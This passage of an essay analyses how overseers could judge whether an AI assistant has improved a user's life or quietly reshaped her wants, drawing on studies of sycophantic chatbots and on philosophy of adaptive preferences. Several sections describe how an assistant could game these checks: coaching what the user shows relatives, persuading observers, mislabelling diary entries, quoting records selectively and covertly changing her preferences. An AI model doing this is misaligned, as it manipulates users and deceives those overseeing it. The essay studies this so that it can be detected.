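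The wording of the question can make this worse. Zou and colleagues define wellbeing as a match between a person's actual and ideal life, and they told observers to answer from the other person's point of view. A student, for example, had to judge whether her father *thinks* his life is close to his ideal. If Marta's sister answers that question correctly, she will say yes, because the assistant has changed Marta's ideal to match the life she already had. The better her sister knows Marta as she is now, the more likely she is to report that change as an improvement.

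The overseers could instead ask Marta's sister whether she thinks Marta's life is going well. The sister would then judge by her own standard, and she may answer that Marta has given up. That is what an overseer with an objective list of goods wants to know. A hedonist has more use for a question about how Marta seems, such as whether she still laughs at things or looks forward to rehearsals. The sister's answer to that question can add something that a satisfaction score leaves out.

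There is a little evidence that observers notice things people don't report about themselves. *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning* compares both kinds of report before and after an exercise programme for older adults. Participants whose observers rated their life satisfaction higher at the start tended to rate it higher themselves at the end. The participants' own first ratings did not predict the observers' later ones. The association was small and seemed to vary between the groups in the trial, so it is weak evidence. The programme also was not meant to change what participants wanted.

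### Coaching what the person shows

An assistant could get a more favorable report from Marta's sister by influencing what Marta tells her, without anyone lying. It might suggest that Marta mention the concert before the job, or remind her to ring on days when she is in a good mood. As Zaki and colleagues point out, people already smile out of politeness or to hide bad feelings, so cheerfulness is weak evidence even without coaching.

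Written messages are the easiest to shape because they don't convey Marta's face or voice, and an assistant can draft the words. A phone call is harder to script, and a weekend visit is harder still, because the visitor will see the state of the kitchen and who calls. Mund and colleagues suggest that loneliness may show less in any single act than in the emotional tone of repeated conversations, which would be tedious for Marta to fake. But an assistant that talks to her every morning could affect that tone without her faking anything.

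### Changing who stays close

An AI can also alter how much Marta's friends and relatives see. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States and 12,766 conversations. They gave a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o different instructions, so that a sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought and a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

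In the opening study, 228 people rated what they would want when seeking advice on a personal matter. They wanted far more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a personal situation with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic version gave them more understanding (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validation (by 0.73) than the neutral one.

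In the third study, 592 people named a confidant they would normally talk to about their problem, and discussed it with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26). People who feel this way have less reason to raise the problem with friends or family, who could then have less to report. However, the study measured only people's expectations and feelings, not what they later told anyone.

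In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal topics. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they did not spend significantly less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

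In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The effect on social satisfaction is small. A randomly chosen person from the group with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than one from the other group about 56% of the time. The researchers planned the measure in advance, but only as an exploratory one. They also chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so everyday conversations might have less effect. Marta's assistant might have more effect, because it had a year and a goal, while the researchers' chatbot had only three weeks and kept no memory between sessions. In a further experiment with 1,099 people,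 a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, so the experiment did not support one way the assistant might weaken Marta's ties.

If the three-week result holds for longer periods, Marta would visit her sister as often as before but enjoy the visits slightly less and perhaps confide less. An overseer who counted the visits would not notice the change.

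In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked more directly at whom people want to ask for advice. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile from a long questionnaire. People became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice after using the first two versions, but not after using the third. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user is recognisably machine-like, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a human adviser.

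If that is right, an assistant's design affects how much a user's friends continue to hear from them. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships could explain part of the drop. Akbulut and colleagues, like Ibrahim and colleagues, asked only the users, and neither team had a friend or relative report changes or rate a user's wellbeing. Their results show how an AI might reduce what observers hear, but not how much worse the observers' reports would become.

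### Persuading the observers

The assistant could also talk to Marta's sister directly. It might send her family updates, or she might use the same product for her own affairs and mention that she is worried about Marta. An AI that serves a whole town will talk to many people's observers.

The AI would not need to know her well to persuade her. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues on political persuasion, in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or opinions had a small effect. The model's size, training and rhetorical strategy mattered more. But in another experiment they describe, by Matz and colleagues in 2024, messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones, and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

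In Akbulut and colleagues' own data, people's opinions of chatbots shifted even though the set topics of conversation were human relationships. After five days, people found it more acceptable to seek advice from a chatbot, by 0.17 points on the rating scale. The increase was 0.45 points for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. A chatbot can probably shift people's opinions of chatbots more easily than it can shift a woman's opinion of her own sister, whom she can phone. People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. In another experiment that Akbulut and colleagues cite, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

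### Shifting what counts as doing well

Those changes in what people find acceptable suggest that observers' reports can also change in a less visible way, through the standard the observer applies. Suppose Marta spends four evenings a week talking to her assistant. A sister who doesn't think a chatbot can be a friend will report that Marta is isolated. If the sister changes her mind about chatbots, she will report that Marta has company, even though Marta's week is the same and the sister observed it correctly both times.

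An AI could shift the standards observers use without trying to change anyone's view of Marta. If it has taught half the town to want less, Marta will look well adjusted now that she no longer fights the council, and her old petitioning would look like a sign of trouble. The average rating would rise even though every observer reported honestly. Overseers might detect the shift by having the same observers rate the same written descriptions of invented lives every year, so that any change in the ratings would come from a change in standards. They could also compare the town with a group of people the AI leaves alone.

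As with a larger survey, asking more observers doesn't cure an error that they share. On Zou and colleagues' estimate, one part of the variation in a single rating is wellbeing and two parts are error. If the errors are independent, averaging three ratings divides the error by three, and wellbeing accounts for

1 / (1 + 2/3) = 60%

of the variation in the average, close to what Zou and colleagues found. Now suppose that half of the error comes from an AI that has influenced everybody around Marta in one direction and everybody around her neighbour in another. Averaging does not reduce that half, and the share falls to

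1 / (1 + 1 + 1/3) = 43%.

With a hundred observers, the share would be 98% if their errors were independent, but only 50% with the AI at work.

Any two observers' reports would also correlate at 0.67 instead of 0.33, because the observers now share the AI's influence as well as their knowledge of Marta. A researcher who judged validity by agreement would conclude that the observers had become twice as accurate.

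### Observers whom the assistant has not reached

The overseers could ask people whom the AI cannot easily influence, such as a cousin abroad or a psychologist who has never met Marta and doesn't use the assistant. They could draw names at random from a list of her acquaintances that predates the assistant, which would also deal with the letter-of-recommendation effect. Leising and colleagues advise choosing observers without regard to the person's preferences, and de Vries and colleagues favour a random choice where possible. If the assistant didn't know whom the overseers would ask, it would have to try to influence everyone on the list. That may not be hard for software that can hold thousands of conversations at once, but more people would then be in a position to mention those conversations.

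These observers know less. Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 samples of personality ratings, covering 44,178 people, and found that seeing a person often makes ratings somewhat more accurate, but large gains require intimacy. A colleague who has sat next to Marta for ten years may still know little about her. Much of wellbeing is also harder to see than personality. Mund and colleagues note that casual acquaintances can judge within seconds how extraverted someone is, but may well miss that she is lonely.

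Observers whom the assistant has not influenced are often people who don't know Marta well now. The cousin remembers how she used to be but has not seen her for three years, so he can't say whether she has changed. The psychologist sees her now and judges her by a professional standard that the assistant has not influenced. He may also know what induced inertia is and ask about it. But he has only an hour, and nearly everything he learns comes from Marta's own account. (An AI judge could read a year of her messages instead, but those are her own account too.) The psychologist may well notice if she is depressed and hiding it badly. To find out whether she has stopped wanting things that she would still be glad to have, he needs someone who knew what she wanted before, and the people who knew that best are the ones she still talks to.

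## Breadth of activity

A diary of how Marta spends her time would show her overseers what she does, whatever she or her sister says. The breadth of her activities may be informative because addiction and direct brain stimulation both tend to narrow a life to one pursuit, and some studies find that people in a good mood do more varied things.

### Lives that narrow

*Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* describes the syndrome behind a modern diagnosis of alcohol dependence as heavy drinking that responds less and less to outside circumstances or harmful consequences. Most drinkers drink differently at a wedding, on a work night and after a doctor's warning, but these differences shrink as a person becomes dependent.

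According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways over food and water. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats with continuous access to this stimulation may press a lever to get it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a similar case in a 48-year-old woman whose brain electrode, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She tampered with the device to make it stronger and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. As her compulsive use continued, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*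 (2008) quotes the report at length.

Anyone who read a week of her diary would have seen that something was wrong. She knew it too, and at times begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, though she demanded it back after each short break. Marta has made no such request. Breadth of activity is good for detecting compulsion, in which one want crowds out the others. It is less reliable for detecting induced inertia, which weakens wants in general, because someone in that state may still go to work, cook dinner and turn up wherever people expect her.

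### A score for Marta's week

Researchers on ageing often measure breadth with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory for how widely something is spread over a set of categories. If someone spends a share p₁ of her time on the first of m activities, p₂ on the second and so on, then

diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ) / log m

An activity that takes no time adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 for a person who does only one thing and 1 for a person who divides her time equally among all m activities.

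Suppose Marta records 80 hours in eight categories during a week when her orchestra is not rehearsing. Paid work takes half her time, so it adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the sum, using base-2 logarithms. Television takes a quarter of her time and adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The last two columns show a later week, after the assistant has filled her evenings.

| Activity | Hours | −p log₂ p | Hours later | −p log₂ p |
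|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Television | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Housework | 10 | 0.375 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Talking to the assistant | 10 | 0.375 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Viola practice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Friends | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Exercise | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Volunteering | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 80 | 1.75 | 80 | 2.25 |

Since log₂ 8 is 3, her diversity is 1.75/3, or 0.58, in the first week and 2.25/3, or 0.75, in the later one.

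Some researchers measure how often people do each activity instead of how many hours they spend on it. *Activity Diversity and Its Associations With Psychological Well-Being Across Adulthood* (Lee, Koffer and colleagues, 2016) counted the days on which people did each of seven activities, so ten minutes of exercise in a day counted as much as three hours. *Does type or diversity of activities delay aging-related cognitive decline?* used the number of times a month that people did four types of activity. A plain count of different activities can give nearly the same ranking as entropy. The two correlated at 0.98 in the data behind *Activity Diversity and Well-Being in Daily Life* (Luo, Moulder and colleagues, 2024).

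### Whether people with varied weeks are happier

The evidence that breadth goes with wellbeing is mixed. In *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*, Heller, Shi and colleagues tracked people's locations and asked about their moods, and found that people felt better on days when they went to more varied places. But Lee and colleagues had 793 American adults report their activities on eight consecutive days, and again about ten years later. After adjusting for personality, health and other differences, they found no overall relation between diversity of activities and depression, good or bad feelings, or psychological wellbeing, a score that covers purpose and personal growth, among other things.

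The relation with psychological wellbeing depended on age. A diversity score 0.1 higher (about one standard deviation) was associated with psychological wellbeing about 0.13 standard deviations higher among people aged 60 to 74, and about 0.13 lower among people aged 24 to 34. The younger people with the most varied weeks spent most of their time on children and paid work, so Lee and colleagues suggest that their variety reflected the strain of many obligations. Among people aged 35 to 59, Marta's age group, diversity was unrelated to psychological wellbeing.

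Even in the oldest group, the signal is weak. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 54% of people with above-average wellbeing have above-average diversity, compared with 46% of people with below-average wellbeing. Learning that someone's week was more varied than average therefore multiplies the odds that their wellbeing is above average by about 1.2.

Luo and colleagues asked 129 retired people in Switzerland seven times a day for two weeks what they were doing and how they felt. On average, they felt no better on days when their activities were more varied, and people whose days were generally more varied were no happier than the rest. They did feel slightly better on days with more sport, walks or company and slightly worse on days with more rest, but each extra occasion made a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

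When breadth of activity and wellbeing go together, it is unclear which causes the other. Two researchers from the location study told the University of Miami (2020) that good feelings may also drive people to seek rewarding experiences more often. Personality could produce both. *Who Has Active Lifestyles?* (Lee, Charles and colleagues, 2021) found in two samples that extraverted people had more varied activities, and in the ten-year study they also reported higher psychological wellbeing. The ten-year study had only two rounds of diaries, so it could not establish the direction of causation either. People whose activity diversity had risen tended to feel slightly more positive, by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale for each 0.1 increase in diversity, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

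*Participation and the Well-Being of Older Adults with ADL Disabilities* used five rounds of data on older people who had difficulty with everyday tasks such as dressing or bathing. Those who took part in more activities tended to have higher wellbeing later. The effects were small, and the study's design can't show that participation caused the higher wellbeing. Participation is also not quite the same as breadth of activity.

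The direction of causation matters once the assistant tries to raise the score, because a more varied week will help Marta only if variety is a cause of wellbeing.

### How an assistant fills a calendar

The assistant needs little skill to produce the later week in the table. It could book the viola practice, suggest a walk when the television goes on, and award points for trying something new. Marta would go along because the bookings were already made and she had no strong wish to do anything else. Her score would rise from 0.58 to 0.75 even if she cared about none of the new activities.

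Lee and colleagues' way of counting would make this even easier. Marta would get a perfect score of 1 if the assistant got her to spend ten minutes a day on every activity on their list, including paid work. If the assistant kept the diary, it could also raise the score without changing her week. It could file half of its conversations with her under friends and the other half under viola practice, on the grounds that they had talked about Brahms, which would raise the first week's score from 0.58 to 0.63.

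Inertia may even increase breadth of activity once an AI does the planning, because someone with few wishes of her own has little reason to turn down a suggestion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of satisfied people and 30% of people in a state of inertia have varied weeks, so the likelihood ratio is 2. An assistant then offers everyone a fuller calendar. Satisfied people decline much of it because they have other plans, so the share with varied weeks rises only to 65%. People in a state of inertia accept, and their share rises to 80%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.8, so a varied week is now slight evidence against satisfaction.

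Doing more activities could also benefit Marta, who might come to enjoy the walks or make a friend while volunteering. Lee and colleagues think that programmes introducing older adults to new activities might benefit them, and they call for randomized experiments to test this. But the score would rise by the same amount whether or not she enjoyed anything.

### The contented specialist

A monk who spends his days in prayer and a cellist who practises for eight hours will both score low on breadth of activity, however content they are. Researchers on ageing have long disagreed about whether people do better with a few pursuits or many. *A DIVERSE LIFE IS A BETTER LIFE?* (Lin and Fung, 2023) contrasts the view that varied activities give people knowledge and purpose with the theory of selective optimization with compensation, which holds that successful ageing depends on concentrating on fewer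 areas of life.

Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) describe a more extreme case, a survey of people with locked-in syndrome. They are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, and communicate by moving an eye or eyelid to choose letters. Of those who responded, 72% reported being moderately happy. Their average was +3 on a scale from −5 to +5, on which +4 meant almost as well as in the best period of their lives before the illness. The others, who were much more likely to be in pain, reported being very unhappy. Both groups could do very little, so breadth of activity would not have distinguished the happy from the unhappy.

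Overseers could avoid penalizing the monk by comparing each person only with their own past. But people also narrow their activities for ordinary reasons, such as illness or retirement. In Lee and colleagues' study, activity diversity fell over ten years for 62% of middle-aged participants and 72% of older ones. An AI whose reward depended on preventing such declines would have an incentive to pester people who were happily giving things up.

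### Liking and wanting

A diary records what people pursue, but neuroscientists have found that how strongly people pursue something can differ from how much they enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, call the two "wanting" and "liking". In their account, the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking, and repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive, so that the person wants the drug more and more without liking it any better.

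Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas and never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. When experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as normal rats do, which researchers use as a sign of liking. Parkinson's patients, who are also short of dopamine, can be apathetic about milkshakes but still rate them normally when they taste them.

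People can also seek a drug without getting pleasure from it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce pleasure or a measurable effect on the heart, and the users said that both buttons delivered a placebo. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted that they had tried the two equally. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that a drug that raises dopamine in ordinary people does not increase their ratings of pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge correlates with how much more of a drug people want, but only weakly with how much they like it.

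Wireheading may be less pleasant than the picture of endless bliss suggests. Berridge and Kringelbach believe that the so-called pleasure electrodes in rats and humans mostly produced wanting, with little true pleasure. If so, some of the people and animals who kept pressing for stimulation enjoyed it far less than they appeared to, and a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to object to wireheading.

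The dopamine-depleted rats resemble a person with induced inertia, because they would have left any undo option alone whether or not they liked their condition. To find out what the rats liked, the experimenters had to watch their reactions to tastes. Marta's overseers could likewise learn more from how she seems during a rehearsal than from whether she attends.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

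Liking and wanting can also diverge, though more mildly, when people talk to an AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

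Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. At one end, the chatbot was "relationship-seeking": it was warm, joked, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings. At the other end, it was "relationship-avoiding", meaning cold and formal. The researchers randomized which version people used, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

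After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and partly because they came to find the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

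Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week people rated how sad they were that the conversations had finished, and those with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher on average. Their sadness also grew faster over the month. They felt 10 points better understood, although that feeling declined over the weeks. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more. At the end, they were almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this a month later.

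Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on ratings, so they let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the four-week study, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. This difference may have other causes, because people were not randomly assigned to the longer or shorter study. Averaged across their versions, relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye.

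The month of conversations did not discernibly benefit people's health. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood slightly more than the other kind just after a session, by 2.5 points on average, but this advantage shrank with time. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the estimated difference between the two kinds of chatbot was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

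Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal.

The participants' attendance is not evidence of wanting, because they were paid £12 an hour and had a schedule to follow. The evidence of wanting is mainly the sadness and intentions they reported, and sadness that something pleasant is over can also be a sign of liking. Liking and wanting also moved in the same direction for 63% of people. Continued use is therefore still some evidence of enjoyment, but an overseer who saw only that people kept coming back could not identify the 23%. A record of activities can also miss a drop in enjoyment, as in the earlier experiment,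 where people with a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as before but enjoyed it less.

### Starting unprompted and persisting at a cost

Overseers could instead ask whether Marta starts things without a reminder and keeps going when they get difficult. Both are evidence against inertia, since a person who wants nothing in particular has no reason to cross town in the rain for a rehearsal.

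Neither persistence nor initiative shows that someone likes what they do. Rats will run uphill over hurdles and endure electric shocks to their feet to reach a lever that stimulates their brains. In people, continuing to drink despite the harm is a key diagnostic feature of alcohol dependence. *Alcohol use disorder symptoms are associated with greater relative value* tested two explanations in student drinkers, and found that those with more symptoms valued alcohol more highly but gave no less weight to its drawbacks. Their persistence was a fair measure of how much they wanted to drink. Compulsion can also drive initiative. Robinson and Berridge quote the observation that people with addictions show considerable ingenuity in solving the new problems they face every day in raising money, finding a supplier and negotiating a purchase.

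But compulsion usually has one target. If Marta put effort into several unrelated things without being prompted, neither compulsion nor inertia would explain it well. Such effort is better evidence than a high diversity score, and an assistant can't produce it just by booking a walk.

But the assistant could make prompted activities look unprompted. It might mention that a neighbour is starting a choir, and days later Marta might ask about joining, believing the idea was hers. It might arrange a lift, so that going out in the rain looks like dedication but takes her no effort. It could also try to make her want the activities. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversation made participants more inclined to seek AI companionship, though a chatbot can probably create a wish for more of the product more easily than a wish to practise the viola.

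The overseers could switch off the assistant's suggestions for a month and see what Marta keeps up. She would probably stop doing anything she did only because of a reminder. But she might keep up some activities out of habit, and she might drop things she enjoyed, because she had never had to arrange them herself.

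## Consistency with the person's past values

A record of Marta's week shows what she does, but not whether she ever hoped to do it. Her old letters and petitions would show more, so the overseers could use them to ask whether the Marta of two years ago would approve of her life now. She probably wouldn't, because she wanted to leave the printing firm and live near her sister, and she has done neither.

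The survey and her sister's reports follow Marta's present outlook, but this test applies her old one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides notation for the difference. Standard models of AI decision-making use one reward function R, which gives a value to moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The paper uses a family of such functions, where θ stands for a person's values at the time and the AI can change θ. The same event can then have two values:

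R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

To run the consistency test, the overseers need a record of the person's past values, an interpretation of that record and a description of her present life. Only the record can stay fixed, and only if somebody made it before the AI had influence over her. The interpretation and the description are produced when the test is run, and the AI may help with both.

### How an AI could improve the verdict

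The assistant's makers might have it interview every new user about their values on the first day, but the assistant could influence the answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready to report. If so, the assistant can affect Marta's answers by asking about her pleasant evenings before asking about her dull job, or by remarking that many people her age come to want less upheaval. If it then records that she values a quiet life, she will easily pass the test later. People who grow up with AI assistants may have no adult outlook that predates their use of them.

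An AI can also mislead overseers by quoting an old record selectively, because people contradict themselves. Suppose Marta's emails contain 200 remarks about her job, 150 of them unhappy and 50 contented. An assistant that summarizes the emails could quote ten contented remarks, all of them genuine. Ten remarks drawn at random would all be contented less than once in a million tries, so the overseers should draw a random sample themselves.

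The overseers still have to decide what the remarks mean. General values are easy to reinterpret because they fit many different lives. Marta once wrote that she wanted her work to matter to people, and the assistant can point out that forty colleagues get their wages on time because of her. Specific values go out of date. If the council replaces the old bus line with a tram, the overseers can't tell from Marta's petition whether she would have been pleased. They might instead ask readers who don't use the assistant to interpret her old emails. These readers would also see descriptions of two lives and say which one she would have preferred, without knowing which one she leads. Whoever writes the descriptions would still have some influence over the answer, since they could write that she "sees her sister regularly" when she sees her twice a year.

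Asking Marta what she used to want is the least reliable method. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that people who go through a profound change lose access to what experiences were like for them before it. Marta might then describe her past honestly but inaccurately. The assistant could also change how she remembers it by repeatedly telling her how tired she was in those days. She may come to believe that she never wanted to move and was only run down.

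### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his indifference does little to justify keeping them from him. Elster asks why satisfied wants should be the test of a good outcome when the process that shaped the wants had already ruled out the alternatives.

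Like the fox who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, Marta has come to want what fits her circumstances. But the grapes really were out of reach, while the assistant may easily have been able to find Marta a job near her sister. It may have changed what she wanted only because that was easier.

Adjusting one's wants is not always a mistake. Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which a person sees that some options are closed and deliberately learns to want what she can have. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) accepts the contrast but argues that Elster never explains it properly. Consciousness can't be the whole difference, for example, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including wanting dinner.

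Colburn's own answer is covert influence, meaning influence that explains someone's commitment only so long as she doesn't know about it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience leave wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If the manager tells them about the frames, the explanation has to change. Either they find their own reasons for wanting the ice cream, or they disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

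Marta already knows what her assistant did, and she hasn't disowned the result. On Colburn's account, she should therefore have her own reasons for her quiet life. His example doesn't cover induced inertia, in which a person may have no such reasons and still not mind. The overseers could ask Marta for her reasons, but the assistant will have given her some during their year of conversations.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes a different clue, which is whether the person's preferences are coherent. They are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. In Colburn's summary, the fox changes his mind about one bunch of grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good. Marta might likewise insist that her own town suits her while envying every colleague who moves closer to family. This clue would expose a clumsy change of outlook, but over a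 year of conversations the AI could remove the envy too.

Some people want their wants to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Giang, who prizes seriousness and regards joking as a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. Colburn mentions someone who fails at character planning and knowingly hires an expert in covert persuasion to do it for him. Before her wants changed, Marta might have been so worn out by her quarrels that she would have welcomed help in caring less. The overseers should therefore ask whether she would have approved of the change in her wants as well as the life.

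### Old values are not always a good standard

Someone can be satisfied with a life that her earlier self would have rejected. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest in music and the emotional side of life, and is now committed to particle physics. She would fail a test of consistency with her past values even if she loved her work. If real satisfaction required passing that test, nobody could grow into a good life they hadn't already imagined.

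Passing the test doesn't guarantee satisfaction either. People can get what they wanted and dislike it, as Marta might if she moved near her sister and they fought every weekend. Earlier pressure may also have produced the old values. Nussbaum's chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. If an AI had kept her in the marriage and made her comfortable with it, the result might have been mostly consistent with her earlier values.

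In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central human capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be, whether or not they currently want them. To limit paternalism, she asks governments to secure each capability and let people decide whether to use it. Marta has the capability to move house, so she does well by that measure, but her not using it is as ambiguous as the unused undo option. Nussbaum also has a demanding idea of choice that involves critical reasoning, and she admits that many lives don't contain choice of this kind. Her standard would therefore give the overseers a reason to find out whether Marta still thinks critically about her own life.

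The philosopher Serene Khader rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines them by three conditions. They are inconsistent with basic flourishing, people form them in conditions that don't support it, and people might be persuaded to change them after scrutinizing them and experiencing better conditions. Marta has a home, a wage and an orchestra, so her contentment probably doesn't meet the first condition. But the overseers could test the third by arranging for her to spend two months near her sister, with the assistant switched off, and seeing whether she wants to come back.

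Khader also describes mistakes outsiders make that apply to reading old records. One is to treat a choice made in a bad situation as the person's considered preference. Marta stayed at the printing firm for years before she had an assistant, and a careless or motivated reader could cite this as proof that she liked it there. Another is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one, as overseers with busy careers might do with Marta's evenings.

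Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences more broadly. They hold that many are fully rational, and that the person's own judgment on reflection separates the worthy ones from the rest. This is sensible for someone who has got used to a small flat. But Marta's judgment would come from her altered outlook, so it would add little to her survey score of nine.

### Judging across a change of self

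The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out the philosopher L. A. Paul's reason to doubt the earlier self's competence. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child. A childless person doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and if she becomes one, she will judge it by different values. Similarly, the earlier Marta had never lived without her restlessness, so she may have disapproved of the quiet life partly because she didn't know how it feels.

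Critics reply that people can learn a good deal in advance, from similar experiences or from others who have been through the change. In one of their examples, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a positive experience that they can't describe, and this seems reason enough to look. Before she changed, Marta could have asked other people who had used the assistant. But their testimony would be much weaker evidence than the testimony about the box, because the assistant had shaped their outlook too.

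A person may also reject her later opinion in advance. The encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to consider him gone if that happens. The young man would not trust his later self to judge whether things had turned out well, however content that later self might be.

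Pettigrew tries to give weight to the values of both the past and present selves. He opposes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who found it strange to decide anything on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for Roshni's education and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Similarly, Blandine's earlier self gave up time with friends to practise and study, and Blandine would not have won her place in physics without this work. Pettigrew concludes that she may consider her earlier self's love of music when she decides. He also argues that such sacrifices can even create an obligation to do so.

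His method is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their values. Suppose, with invented scores, that Marta's old values rate staying where she is at 4 and moving at 8, while her present values rate staying at 9 and moving at 7. If the old values have weight α and the present ones 1 − α, then

staying = 4α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 5α
moving = 8α + 7(1 − α) = 7 + α

Moving is the better option if α is more than one third. Pettigrew thinks there are few strict rational limits on the weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present self, for example through shared values. This would help a manipulative AI, because the more it changed Marta, the less her old objections would count. Weight based on past sacrifice is safer, because if Marta spent ten years saving for a flat near her sister, the assistant can't undo that.

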